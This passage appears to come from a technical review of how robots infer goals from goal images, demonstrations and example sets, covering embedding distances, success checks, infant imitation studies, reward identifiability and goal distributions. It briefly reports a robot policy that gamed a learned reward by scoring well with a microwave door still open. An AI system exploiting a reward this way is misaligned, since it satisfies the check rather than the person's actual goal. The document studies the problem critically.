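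Learned estimates of progress have not replaced plain distance between embeddings as a way to choose actions. *Progress-JEPA* (2026), a newer method, also learns how many steps separate two pictures. It reports using this estimate to choose actions on two tasks, moving through a doorway and reaching with an arm, but it still used plain distance on its two object-moving tasks. Learning about time did improve the embeddings, and success on a task with a cube was 14.2 percentage points higher than for a comparable model without that training.

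### Planning towards a picture today

Much current work builds on *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which combines an encoder trained on a very large collection of videos with a predictor trained on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The encoder turns each picture into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell. For a candidate sequence of movements *â*, the predictor *P* estimates what the grid will be afterwards, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest

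*E*(*â*) = ‖*P*(*â*; *s*ₖ, *z*ₖ) − *z*_g‖₁.

Here *z*ₖ is the grid for the current picture, *s*ₖ is the current state of the gripper and *z*_g is the grid for the goal image. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The robots picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy the researchers had retrained on similar data to work from goal images, succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials.

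For these tasks the robot received three pictures instead of one. The first showed the object in the gripper, the second near its destination, and the third in place. The robot worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, switching automatically whether or not the scene matched. It therefore never had to decide whether a scene was close enough to the picture. A planner can work without a threshold for "close enough" because it only ranks its options, but a success check needs one. A distance that ranks movements fairly well may still have no value that separates success from failure.

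Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tested such distances directly. For each of 360 simulated situations they carried out 300 candidate sequences of movements in the simulator and compared the resulting pictures with the goal image, so errors in prediction could play no part. With a good measure, a successful outcome would almost always be closer to the goal image than a failed one. With DINOv3, a widely used encoder, it was closer in 51.4% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. The cells showing the background contributed 64.1% of the total difference and those showing the robot 33.1%, which left 2.8% for the object. (The mug in the calculation above fills 0.9% of its picture.)

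They also tested six encoders on 21 tasks of placing an object. For every encoder, the rank correlation between the distance to the goal image and the object's true distance from its goal was at most 0.11, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Comparing the centre of the object's outline in the two pictures gave 0.87. The gap in completed tasks was much smaller, with the robot placing the object in 8 of the 21 tasks using DINOv3's distance and in 9 using the outlines. However, the object ended up 41 cm from its goal on average with DINOv3, compared with 19 cm with the outlines. Both results come from pictures with the robot's arm digitally left out. When the arm was visible, the robot succeeded in only 3 tasks using DINOv3's distance and in 8 using the outlines.

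The arm's position can affect the measured distance to the goal image much more than the object's position does. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated hand and object independently in nine tasks. Moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as moving only the object off its target by the task's success threshold. The bias persisted with raw pixels and with several encoders, including V-JEPA 2's. A check strict enough to catch the misplaced object would therefore also reject a perfectly placed one if the hand were 5 cm from its position in the goal image. A simple linear formula could recover the object's position from the embeddings, but the distance gave that information very little weight.

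But the arm does not always dominate the distance. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) examines LeWorldModel, a small model whose encoder learns only from recordings of the task. The task is Push-T, a simulation in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Relative to the tolerances for success, the block's position affected the distance three to four times as much as the pusher's. The block is larger than the pusher in these pictures, which probably explains part of the difference.

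LeWorldModel's distance plateaus like the pixel measure, but less abruptly. When the block was 16 pixels out of place, the distance was already 59% of its typical value for two unrelated scenes, and at 32 pixels it was 88%. In simulated mazes, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) found that the distance was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could be misleadingly small for a similar-looking spot on the wrong side of a wall.

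If the measured distance to the goal image changes little far from the goal, that is a serious problem for a planner that starts there. It matters less for a success check, which mostly has to distinguish good final states from near misses, because the distance still changes steeply near the goal. Giving the arm too much weight in the distance, however, makes the check unreliable even when the object is almost in place.

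### Repairs to the measure

One way to help planners is to supply intermediate goal images. In Sakib and colleagues' tests, a planner aiming at the final goal image failed in all 72 attempts to move an object. With the same distance measure, it succeeded in 65 when it aimed at the frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the task. The measure's heavy weighting of the arm helped here, because an arm that follows the recorded poses tends to carry the object along with it. This probably also explains much of the benefit of V-JEPA 2's three goal images. The last image in any such series still includes incidental details, so using it to check the final result is as difficult as before.

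Another approach measures how far things have moved. In Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, a network divides each picture into regions that often correspond to objects. The program then finds the cheapest way to shift each region from its place in one picture to its place in the other. In its basic form the cost is

min over π of Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ ‖ξᵢ − ξⱼ‖²,

where πᵢⱼ is the amount of the region that moves from cell *i* to cell *j*, and ξᵢ and ξⱼ are the positions of the two cells. Under this formula a mug 30 cm out of place costs about 56 times as much as one 4 cm out of place, while the sum of squared pixel differences only doubled. Wen and colleagues' version also lets part of a region appear or vanish at a price, since objects can leave the camera's view.

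Their system solved 93 of 108 simulated tasks with a robot arm, while V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2, solved 38. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a better predictor while keeping its original distance measure raised its total to 63, so the regions and the new measure can account for only about half of the improvement. A region may also cover two objects or only half of one.

Liu and Ding instead looked only at the cells that show the object to be moved, and trained a small network to read the object's position from them in metres. No one had to label any positions, because the robot can calculate from its joint positions how far its gripper has carried an object. A planner using this measure placed the object in 15 of the 21 tasks, as many as one given the true position. A threshold such as 3 cm is also easier to choose than an embedding distance such as 0.4, which is hard for a person to interpret.

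Their method needs the outline of the object to be moved, so someone or something must first choose that object. Other repairs rely on similar choices. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), the designers select variables in a simulator, such as an object's position, and train the embeddings so that the distance between them follows those variables. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaces the goal image with a target placement for the robot or an object, and a network fills in the rest of the goal's embedding from the current scene. The napkin's expected place would then be roughly where it lies when the robot starts, rather than where it lay when somebody took a goal photograph, perhaps a day earlier.

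Some systems compute no explicit distance to the goal image and instead give it as input to a learned policy. Other objects in the image can still cause problems. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) compares such a policy with one that receives marks on the image showing what to push and where. With three objects on the table, the goal-image policy succeeded in 40% of attempts to move or group objects, and the policy given marks succeeded in 70%. The researchers suspect that the goal-image policy responded too strongly to accidental shifts of other objects, which would be the same problem the pixel measure has.

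### What a picture cannot show

A goal image can also leave out part of the target state. Batra and colleagues point out that if an object isn't visible in the image, any place out of the camera's view fits equally well. It is also hard to show in a picture that one object belongs inside another. A photograph of a closed drawer looks the same whether the spoons are in the drawer or in the bin. Batra and colleagues suggest using a sequence of pictures from well-chosen positions. For the drawer, one of those pictures would have to show it open, and the robot would then need some other indication that it should finish by closing it.

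One camera also gives limited information about depth. Ebert and colleagues used two webcams for tasks such as lifting an object to a particular point, because a single view left that point ambiguous. A camera at table height would have the same problem with the mug. Moving the mug from 100 to 105 cm from the lens uses up the person's whole 5 cm tolerance in that direction but shrinks its image by less than 5%, from 60 pixels wide to 57. A camera above the table would show this movement clearly but would be worse at showing whether the mug was standing on the cloth or on a folded napkin.

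The goal image generally has to be taken from the same position as the robot's camera. A photograph from the person's phone would differ from the robot's view at nearly every pixel, even if everything on the table were arranged correctly. V-JEPA 2's planner is also sensitive to the camera's position, because it has to infer from the picture which way the robot will move. The researchers tried several positions by hand until one worked well in all their experiments.

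Some relevant features aren't visible in an image. An opaque kettle looks the same full or empty, and a pan on a stove may look the same hot or cold. A jar lid can be tight or just resting on the thread, and a fridge door a few millimetres short of its seal can easily look closed. If the person cares about any of these, a better measure of the distance between images won't help. The robot would have to weigh the kettle, measure the pan's temperature or try to turn the lid.

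The photograph also doesn't show which visible differences matter. Suppose the mug has moved, the napkin has turned and the light has changed between the robot's first view of the table and the goal image, but the person only wanted the mug moved. The robot also can't tell from the photograph which unchanged parts of the scene matter. The plate may be in the same place because it has to stay there, or because nobody had a reason to touch it.

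The neighbour who wants his mug's handle towards his right hand could therefore provide the same photograph as someone who doesn't care about the handle. A sentence can also fit more than one goal, because it usually mentions only some of the relevant features and describes them loosely. A photograph shows the visible features fairly precisely but doesn't indicate which of them matter.

Goal images can also be impractical, because someone has to do the robot's task before photographing the result, unless a program generates or edits the picture. *V-JEPA 2* notes that outside the laboratory it may be more natural to express goals in other forms, such as language.

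### The photograph of the mug as a check

Suppose the designer avoids all the trouble with pixels and embeddings. The check uses the exact positions of the objects and compares them with the positions in the photograph, where the mug is 17 cm to the right of the plate and neither forward nor back. It requires the mug's centre to be within 2 cm of that spot, and the handle to be within 15° of the photographed angle. The accepted positions form a disc of

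π × 2² ≈ 12.6 cm²,

or about 21% of the 60 cm² that the person would accept. The 15° limit again passes only one handle angle in twelve, so if the handle is equally likely to point in any direction, the check accepts about 1.7% of the intended states.

A check against the photograph may also require the napkin to be within 2 cm of its place in the picture. If someone has nudged it farther than that before the robot starts, the robot has to move it back to pass, although the person giving the task never asked for that. A robot that leaves the napkin alone fails even if it places the mug exactly as pictured. That robot would pass Batra and colleagues' no-harm test, which compares the napkin's position with its position at the start of the task.

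The table compares these checks with two others, again for a mug that stands upright.

| What the check requires | Accepted area | Intended positions accepted | Intended states accepted | Falsely accepted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre within 7.5 cm | 177 cm² | 100% | 100% | 117 cm² |
| Centre within 2 cm | 12.6 cm² | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| Centre within 2 cm, handle within 15° | 12.6 cm² | 21% | 1.7% | 0 |
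| The same, and the napkin within 2 cm, after someone has nudged it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre within 2 cm, but the photograph shows the mug 19 cm to the right and 4 cm forward | 12.6 cm² | 13% | 13% | 4.6 cm² |

The first two rows use the same photograph and consider only the mug's position. The first accepts every intended state, plus an additional area nearly twice the size of the intended one, while the second rejects about four-fifths of the intended states. So a goal image doesn't always specify too much.

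Raising the threshold is a poor remedy for a strict check if one number has to cover every feature, as it does in the distances between whole pictures. Suppose the check combines the two errors into

*d*² = (position error / 2 cm)² + (handle error / 15°)².

The threshold on *d* would have to rise to 180/15 = 12 to accept every handle angle. A mug with the photographed handle angle would then pass anywhere within 24 cm of its place, including the middle of the plate. Removing the handle from the formula would accept every angle without loosening the position requirement, but the designer can only do that if someone has told her that the handle doesn't matter.

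In the last row, the person photographs a different but equally acceptable arrangement, with the mug near a corner of her rectangle. Part of the 2 cm disc now lies outside the rectangle, so she would reject more than a third of the positions that the check accepts. The check also accepts fewer of the positions she wants than before. She probably wouldn't know that this photograph was worse, because both show the mug where she is happy to have it.

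## What does a demonstration show about the end state?

Instead of photographing the finished table, the person can let the robot watch her set down the mug. The last frame of the recording looks much like her goal photograph, but the recording also includes the table before she started and everything she did in between. Unlike the photograph, it can show that the napkin was already askew at the start and that she never touched it, so turning it wasn't part of the task. But neither shows whether the napkin had to stay where it was.

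A recording can also contain evidence that the last frame doesn't show. For example, a video can show spoons going into a drawer that is closed by the last frame. RoboJev, a model that Chen trained to recognise success from video, did worse when it had only the final frame. In tests on robots and laboratories that weren't in its robot training data, the probability that it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure was 0.776 with the final frame and 0.890 with its usual ten frames.

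The extra footage also records the demonstrator's habits. Suppose she lifts objects higher than necessary and always turns handles towards herself. The high lift appears in the path, but the handle's direction appears in the final scene, where it can't be distinguished from a part of the goal she intended.

### Reach the scene, cause the change or copy the movement

In the recording, the mug starts 20 cm to the left of the plate's centre. The demonstrator lifts it over the plate and sets it down 17 cm to the right of the centre. A robot could try to reproduce the final scene, the change in the mug's position, or the demonstrator's movement. The table shows where the mug ends up if the robot reproduces the final scene by placing it 17 cm to the right of the plate's centre, and where it ends up if the robot reproduces the change by moving it 37 cm to the right.

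| Where the mug starts | Robot reproduces the final scene | Robot reproduces the change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm left of the plate, as in the recording | 17 cm right | 17 cm right |
| 30 cm left | 17 cm right | 7 cm right, partly on the plate |
| 17 cm right | 17 cm right, without moving | 54 cm right, perhaps off the table |

Both readings give the same end state when the mug starts where it did in the recording, so the recording gives no reason to prefer either. Their end states differ only in situations that the recording doesn't contain.

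Each reading leaves some choices open. The final scene could be the mug's position on the table instead of its position relative to the plate. If somebody has since moved the plate 10 cm to the right, putting the mug back in its old place on the table leaves it 7 cm from the plate's centre. The change could be "from the left of the plate to the right of it" instead of 37 cm. Then a mug that starts 30 cm to the left still ends up to the right of the plate, but if the mug starts on the right, the robot has nothing to change.

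Under the movement reading, the demonstration doesn't define a set of final states, because the same finished table passes if the robot lifted the mug over the plate and fails if it slid the mug around the plate. A check of the movement alone would accept a robot that copied the high lift and then put the mug down on its side. Such goals, like the goal of shaking a bottle, fall outside Batra and colleagues' account.

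None of the three readings is right for every demonstration. The person at the table wants a final scene, but someone showing a robot how to push a chair back a little probably wants the change in position, and someone showing it how to shake a bottle wants the movement.

### How infants choose what to copy

Human imitators also choose between copying the movements and copying the end state. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. Some infants saw the mouse end up in a toy house, while others saw the same movements to the same spot with no house there. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually put the mouse in it and ignored the hopping and the noises. They were more likely to copy the hopping when there was no house.

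In *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 37 infants aged 13 months. They changed the set-up slightly because many infants in the original had not cooperated, and added a version in which the toy ended up on a tower. Each infant had one turn with the house, one with the tower and one with a bare board.

| What stood at the end of the board | Copied the end place | Copied the hopping |
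|---|---|---|
| House | 35% | 8% |
| Tower | 30% | 11% |
| Nothing | 3% | 19% |

The percentages are low partly because ten infants did nothing that counted in any of their three turns. The scoring was also lenient about the end location. Choosing the wrong one of the two houses still counted, as did ending anywhere in the last third of the bare board.

Children may be inclined to put things in a house, whatever an adult has just done. The tower doesn't fully answer this objection, since children are also inclined to put things on top of a tower. Sakkalou and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Huang, Heyes and Charman, in which infants saw objects before and after an action but not the action itself. These infants were as likely to produce the result as infants who had watched somebody try and fail. Sakkalou and colleagues nevertheless believe that infants work out what the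 adult intends. A month later, the infants in their study who had copied selectively with the toys also tended to copy deliberate actions more than accidental ones, when only the adult's tone of voice distinguished the two (the correlation was 0.46).

On either account, infants copied the same movement differently because of an object near the end of its path. For a robot designer, this matters more than which account of infants' minds is right.

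What an adult says before a demonstration also affects what infants copy. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2009), in *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate*, showed 39 infants aged 18 months a toy animal hopping or sliding into a house. Infants with no other information put the animal in the house on every trial and copied the hopping or sliding on 46.2% of trials. Another group, who first heard that the animal lived in the house and saw the adult put it there, copied the manner on 77.6% of trials and the end place on 76.3%. A third group, who had discovered by themselves that the animal could go in the house, copied the manner on 37%. The infants seem to have been responding to what the adult had already told them, not just to what they knew. Many also copied both the manner and the end place, so more than one of the three readings may apply to a demonstration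 at once.

Infants also take account of what else the adult could have done. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, had an adult put a toy dog into a house through the chimney. When the door had been open, 13 of 16 infants used the chimney in at least one of their two turns. When the door had been locked, leaving the adult no choice, only 7 of 16 did, although the door was open for the infants' turns. The difference came mostly from the second turn, and many infants used the door as well. Still, the result suggests that infants see an odd route as more deliberate if an easier one was available. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, make the related claim that people see a movement as the goal itself when they cannot explain it another way.

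The meaning of the mug's high lift over the plate depends on such context. If a tall jug stood in the way during the recording, she lifted the mug to avoid it. If the table was clear, the high lift was either a habit or part of what she wanted. A robot may be able to see the jug, but it often won't have heard the conversation before the recording began. These experiments also don't show that infants choose correctly, because the experimenters scored what the infants copied and there was no right answer.

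### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function, which gives a number to every step, under which a demonstrator's behaviour would have been a good choice. A robot can then find its own way to earn the reward from starting scenes that differ from the recording, and a designer might hope to use the same reward to check for success.

A reward of 1 for every step, whatever happens, also fits any recording. All behaviour earns the same under this reward, so the demonstrator could not have done better, but the reward does not specify where the mug should go. This is a standard difficulty for methods that assume the demonstrator behaves optimally, like those Ng and Russell published in 2000.

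Rewards that do give guidance can also differ a great deal and still fit. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a change known as *potential shaping* never alters which behaviour is best. It takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state and changes the reward *R*₁ for going from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* into

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

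where γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted rewards of a whole attempt are added up, each +γΦ cancels against the −Φ of the next step. Over *T* steps the total changes by only

γᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*ₜ here stands for the last state. As the attempt goes on for longer, the first term shrinks to nothing. Every attempt from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

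A check based on the reward of a single step lacks this protection. Suppose each step earns 1 if it ends with the mug inside the person's rectangle and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 inside the rectangle and 0 outside.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Mug enters the rectangle | 1 | 10 |
| Mug stays inside | 1 | 0 |
| Mug leaves | 0 | −10 |
| Mug stays outside | 0 | 0 |

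A robot maximising either reward would put the mug in the rectangle and leave it there. But after shaping, the reward is 0 for a mug at rest anywhere, so a check based on the reward for the finished scene would accept every position or none. Comparing the total reward for whole attempts from the same start would avoid this.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that how much a learner can recover about the reward from unlimited demonstrations depends on what it assumes about the demonstrator. If she always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each of the equally good actions, her behaviour identifies the best actions in every state but not the reward behind them. Any reward that makes exactly those actions best will fit. A constant reward, which is the same whatever she does, is then ruled out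 unless every possible action really was equally good. If she had no preference about where a mug ended up, for example, she would sometimes have left it where it was.

A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more. A common model gives action *a* in state *s* the probability

*P*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β*A*(*s*, *a*)),

where *A* is the amount of reward the action loses compared with the best one, written as a negative number, and β controls how reliably she avoids losses. Her cheap mistakes are then more common than her expensive ones, and their frequencies indicate how much each costs. Skalse and colleagues proved that this fixes the reward up to shaping and one further freedom, which lets rewards move between the possible results of the same action provided that their average stays the same.

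That second freedom can make a success check accept the wrong result. Suppose she ends the attempt by letting go of the mug a little early, and it lands upright nine times in ten and tips over otherwise. With a reward of 1 for upright and 0 for tipped, letting go earns 0.9 on average. It also earns 0.9 on average with a reward of 0 for upright and 9 for tipped. Knocking the mug over on purpose still earns 0, so she has no reason to try it. She would behave identically under both rewards, but a check that accepted only the higher-reward result under the second would accept only mugs lying on their sides. Skalse and colleagues note that this freedom disappears with simpler kinds of reward that can't vary with an action's result.

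The mistake could also affect a robot's behaviour elsewhere. On a table where letting go tips the mug half the time, the original reward averages 0.5, but the other one averages 4.5. The robot would rate the clumsy release five times as highly as before, when it should rate it lower. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that a learned reward can be practically anything wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one.

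Even a perfect demonstrator leaves most of the table unused. If she has never put a mug on the left of the plate, her recordings hardly constrain the reward for a mug there. A reward function that fits the recordings could even rate a mug on the left as an excellent result, if it also penalized carrying one there enough to explain why she never did.

| Difference between the true and the learned reward | Where a robot that maximises the learned reward leaves the mug, in the original setting | What a check based on the learned reward may accept |
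|---|---|---|
| The learned reward is the same everywhere | Anywhere | Everything or nothing |
| All rewards are twice as large | Same places | Same states, if the threshold doubles too |
| Shaping | Same places | Different states, if it reads single steps |
| Rewards moved between results of one action | Same places | Even the opposite of what she wanted |
| Different rewards where she never went | Same places, from the same starts | Almost anything there |

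Skalse and colleagues conclude that ambiguity about the reward is usually harmless if the aim is to compute a best policy and use it in the same environment. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore work without finding the one true reward. However, a success check has to judge robots that are far from perfect, including those that leave the mug where no demonstrator would have put it, and the demonstrations provide the least information about those states.

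These theorems assume unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves as the model specifies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely optimal and don't make mistakes in quite the way the formula requires. A learner with three recordings of one person has less information than the theorems assume.

### Turning a recording into a check

The simplest check, the final-scene reading, compares only the last frame of the recording with the robot's final view. This treats the demonstration as a goal image, so it has the same problems with comparing pixels, handling shadows and setting thresholds. It also ignores the start of the recording, which showed that the demonstrator never touched the napkin.

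A check can instead compare the whole attempt with the whole recording. RoboCLIP, an older method of this kind, produces a reward for an attempt from either a text instruction or a video demonstration, according to Chen's summary. It uses a frozen representation, a network that gets no further training for the task.

Comparing whole videos makes the path count as well as the result. Suppose a simple check scores an attempt by the percentage of its frames that match a 100-frame recording. One robot matches the first 95 frames and then knocks the mug over, so it scores 95%. Another carries the mug around the plate instead of over it but sets it down in the right place. If 60 of its frames don't match, it scores 40%, and any threshold that accepts it also accepts the robot that knocked the mug over. A learned representation of the video may be less crude, but it must still give the last moments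 more weight than the route.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, compare changes instead. They trained a model on successful demonstrations only, including videos of people as well as robots. The model takes four frames and the instruction and predicts how the picture's embedding would change over the next half-second if the task were going well. If *v* is the predicted change and *u* is the change that the camera then records, the main part of the score is

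cos(*u*, *v*) × exp(−|log(‖*u*‖ / ‖*v*‖)|).

The cosine is 1 when the two changes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The other factor, *m*, is 1 when they are equally large and falls as one outgrows the other. The program then subtracts 0.3 × (1 − *m*) and limits the result to between −1 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Observed change, compared with the predicted one | Score |
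|---|---|
| Same direction, same size | 1.00 |
| 60° off, same size | 0.50 |
| Same direction, half or twice the size | 0.35 |
| Almost no change | about −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1.00 |

Dream2Reward gives a lower score to a robot that has stalled with its gripper near the goal, although a method that estimates progress from the picture alone might rate it highly. Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward on 400 recordings of a real robot attempting four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate, and averaged the score over each recording. The chance that a successful recording scored higher than a failed one was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine, two models that estimate progress. Without the instruction, Dream2Reward's figure fell to 0.80, so its result doesn't come from the demonstrations alone.

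The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Half the recordings were human demonstrations, and all 200 of those succeeded. The other half were attempts by a policy, of which 34 succeeded and 166 failed. A score that merely recognised the human demonstrations, and guessed among the policy's attempts, would reach

(200 × 1 + 34 × 0.5) / 234 ≈ 0.93.

The test therefore can't show whether Dream2Reward recognises success or mostly recognises movements that resemble a person's. Better evidence comes from RoboArena, an evaluation of robot policies in which people rated the quality of attempts. In the attempts rated poor, Dream2Reward scored 74.5% of steps below its usual level for the task, compared with 41.3% for Robometer and 6.1% for Robo-Dopamine.

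Zhang and colleagues also used the scores to train policies. In simulation, a robot learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly with Dream2Reward but learned neither task with Robo-Dopamine. Among the 20% of microwave-task checkpoints that each model rewarded most highly, the true success rate was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine, whose policy had found ways to score well with the door still open. On the four real-world tasks, a policy that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 28% using Robometer's scores and 34.5% using Dream2Reward's. These are good results for a training signal, but the microwave task has an end state, a closed door, that few people would disagree about.

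Dream2Reward scores the mug task according to the change reading, in half-second steps. It makes a new prediction from each scene, so it doesn't require a shift of exactly 37 cm. But it rewards movement, so if the mug is already in place and the model correctly predicts no change, the score is 0 even if the person is satisfied. The score is also averaged over an attempt, so the moment when the mug lands, whether 17 or 24 cm from the plate, counts no more than any other. If the demonstrators always turned the handle towards themselves, the predicted change will presumably include that turn.

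### Eight checks for three demonstrations

Suppose the robot has three recordings of the person setting down the mug. In all three, the mug ends up to the right of the plate and near the table's front edge, with its handle towards her. Her only goal was to put it to the right of the plate. She turns the handle towards herself out of habit, and the mug is near the edge because the plate was.

A designer who knows none of this could require any combination of the three features, which gives 2³ = 8 possible checks. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are also eight kinds of final state. She would accept the four in which the mug is to the right of the plate.

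| Features the check requires | Kinds of state accepted | Falsely accepted | Falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Right of the plate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Handle towards her | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Near the front edge | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Right of the plate, handle towards her | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right of the plate, near the front edge | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Handle towards her, near the front edge | 2 | 1 | 3 |
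| All three | 1 | 0 | 3 |

All eight checks accept all three recordings. The same eight would remain after just one recording, or after a thousand more that ended the same way. Her neighbour, who does want the handle turned, could have made identical recordings, but the right check for him is the one that requires the first two features. Only recordings that show some of the features without the others, or some other source of information, could distinguish his goal from hers.

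The check that requires nothing, which corresponds to the constant reward, is the easiest to dismiss, because a person who didn't care where the mug went would hardly have moved it three times. Dismissing any of the others takes stronger assumptions. Suppose the designer had unlimited recordings like these and assumed, as in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, that the demonstrator shows every equally good result at least some of the time. If the handle's direction didn't matter, it would sometimes vary, and if the side didn't matter, the mug would sometimes end up on the left. Neither happens, so the designer would conclude that both matter. That leaves two checks, one for the right side and the handle, and one for all three features. The designer couldn't tell them apart from any number of recordings while the plate stays near the front edge, since any mug beside it is near the edge too. Both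 are wrong for this demonstrator, because the theorem's assumption doesn't allow for habits.

A real table has more features, so more than eight checks are possible. With ten features that might each be required or free, there are 1,024. Even three features allow more than eight checks if a check can accept alternatives, such as a mug that is either to the right of the plate or near the front edge. Three features give eight kinds of state. A check must accept the one in the recordings but can accept or reject each of the other seven, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible checks.

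The checks may give the same results as long as she lays the table in the usual way. But if somebody puts the plate in the middle of the table, the check that requires all three features will reject the mug everywhere she wants it.

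## How can more examples or a question show which features matter?

Suppose the person sets down the mug a fourth time, again to the right of the plate and near the front edge, but with the handle pointing away from her. Four of the eight candidate checks require the handle to point towards her, so they would reject this recording and can be ruled out. Of the other four, one requires nothing, one requires only that the mug be to the right of the plate, one requires only that it be near the front edge, and one requires both.

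If a feature varies across the end states a person accepts, she probably doesn't care about it, and one exception is usually enough to show this. If the feature stays constant, she may require it, or it may have stayed constant by accident. No number of matching examples can prove that she requires it.

Matching examples still provide some evidence. Suppose the robot starts by treating all eight checks as equally likely and assumes the person shows every kind of state she accepts equally often. If a check accepts *m* kinds of state, *n* recordings that fit it have probability (1/*m*)ⁿ under that check. Each new recording therefore makes the strict checks that still fit more probable relative to the loose ones.

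| Recordings so far | Checks left | Most probable check | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all alike | 8 | All three features | 70% |
| A fourth, with the handle turned away | 4 | Right of the plate, near the front edge | 89% |
| A fifth, with the plate in the middle of the table | 2 | Right of the plate | 97% |

After four recordings, the calculation assigns 89% probability to a check that is wrong for her. Only the fifth recording, in which the plate is away from the edge, separates the two features.

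The check that requires nothing remains at the end because it accepts every recording she could make. An example she rejects, such as one with the mug to the left of the plate but otherwise like the first three recordings, would eliminate that check and the other three that ignore the side. She can therefore use rejected examples to eliminate checks that are too loose, as well as accepted ones to eliminate checks that are too strict.

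### Goals as distributions

Positions vary by degrees, so a designer has to decide how much variation makes a feature irrelevant. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, describe a goal by a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. The user supplies 30 to 50 examples of finished scenes, without showing how to produce them. In the simplest version, a program fits a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A state *s* then earns the reward

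*r*(*s*) = −½ (*s* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − μ).

A deviation costs a lot in a feature that hardly varied across the examples and little in one that varied widely.

Suppose that in the person's examples the plate's position along the table varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the mug is always about 17 cm to its right, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If *x*ₚ and *x*ₘ are the positions of the plate and the mug, the reward is

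*r* = −½ [ (*x*ₚ − μₚ)² / 20² + (*x*ₘ − *x*ₚ − 17)² / 2² ].

When the plate is 20 cm to the right of its average position, a mug 17 cm beside it scores −0.5, and a mug at its own average position scores −50.5. A program that recorded only how much each object varied by itself would score the second mug higher, at −0.5, than the first, at about −1.0. The covariance also records how the mug and plate vary together, so the examples specify "beside the plate, wherever the plate is".

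The designer can turn this reward into a success check by adding a threshold, and the accepted positions then form an ellipse. If the person's examples are spread evenly over her 60 cm² rectangle, the smallest ellipse that includes the whole rectangle covers 94.2 cm². It falsely accepts 34.2 cm² outside the rectangle, compared with 46.8 cm² for the smallest disc that includes the rectangle.

Nasiriany and colleagues also set every entry of Σ⁻¹ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero. A feature that varies independently of the others is therefore ignored once its standard deviation exceeds 2 units. If the person's rectangle were measured in centimetres, this rule would keep the mug's sideways position (variance 3) and drop its forward position (variance 8.3), so a mug 40 cm too far forward would still satisfy the goal. In millimetres the rule would drop both positions, and in metres it would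 keep both. The cut-off presumably suited the coordinates of their simulators, but a designer would have to choose it again for any other scale.

A single Gaussian also can't represent alternatives. If she were happy with the mug 17 cm to either side of the plate, the mean of her examples would be the centre of the plate, and a mug there would get the highest reward. For a task with four acceptable locations, Nasiriany and colleagues used a mixture of four Gaussians.

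In another of their simulated tasks, a robot arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. With the fitted distributions, the robot often did about as well as when it learned from the true reward. VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier on the same examples, often failed to learn, possibly because its designers developed it with hundreds or thousands of examples. The robot in the red-object task received the objects' positions directly, so it had to learn which objects mattered but didn't have to learn to see them.

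### What other tasks can teach

Few people would arrange a table 30 times to get a mug moved. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) reduced the requirement to five images of success by training a classifier on many other tasks first. The method works as follows:

1. Collect images of successes and failures for many tasks. For a real robot arm, the researchers used 122 tasks, such as putting one object to the left of another, with about 25 successes and 45 failures each.
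2. Pick one of these tasks and adjust the classifier's parameters θ to fit a few of its successes:

   θ′ = θ − α ∇ Σ *L*(1, *f*(*o*; θ)).

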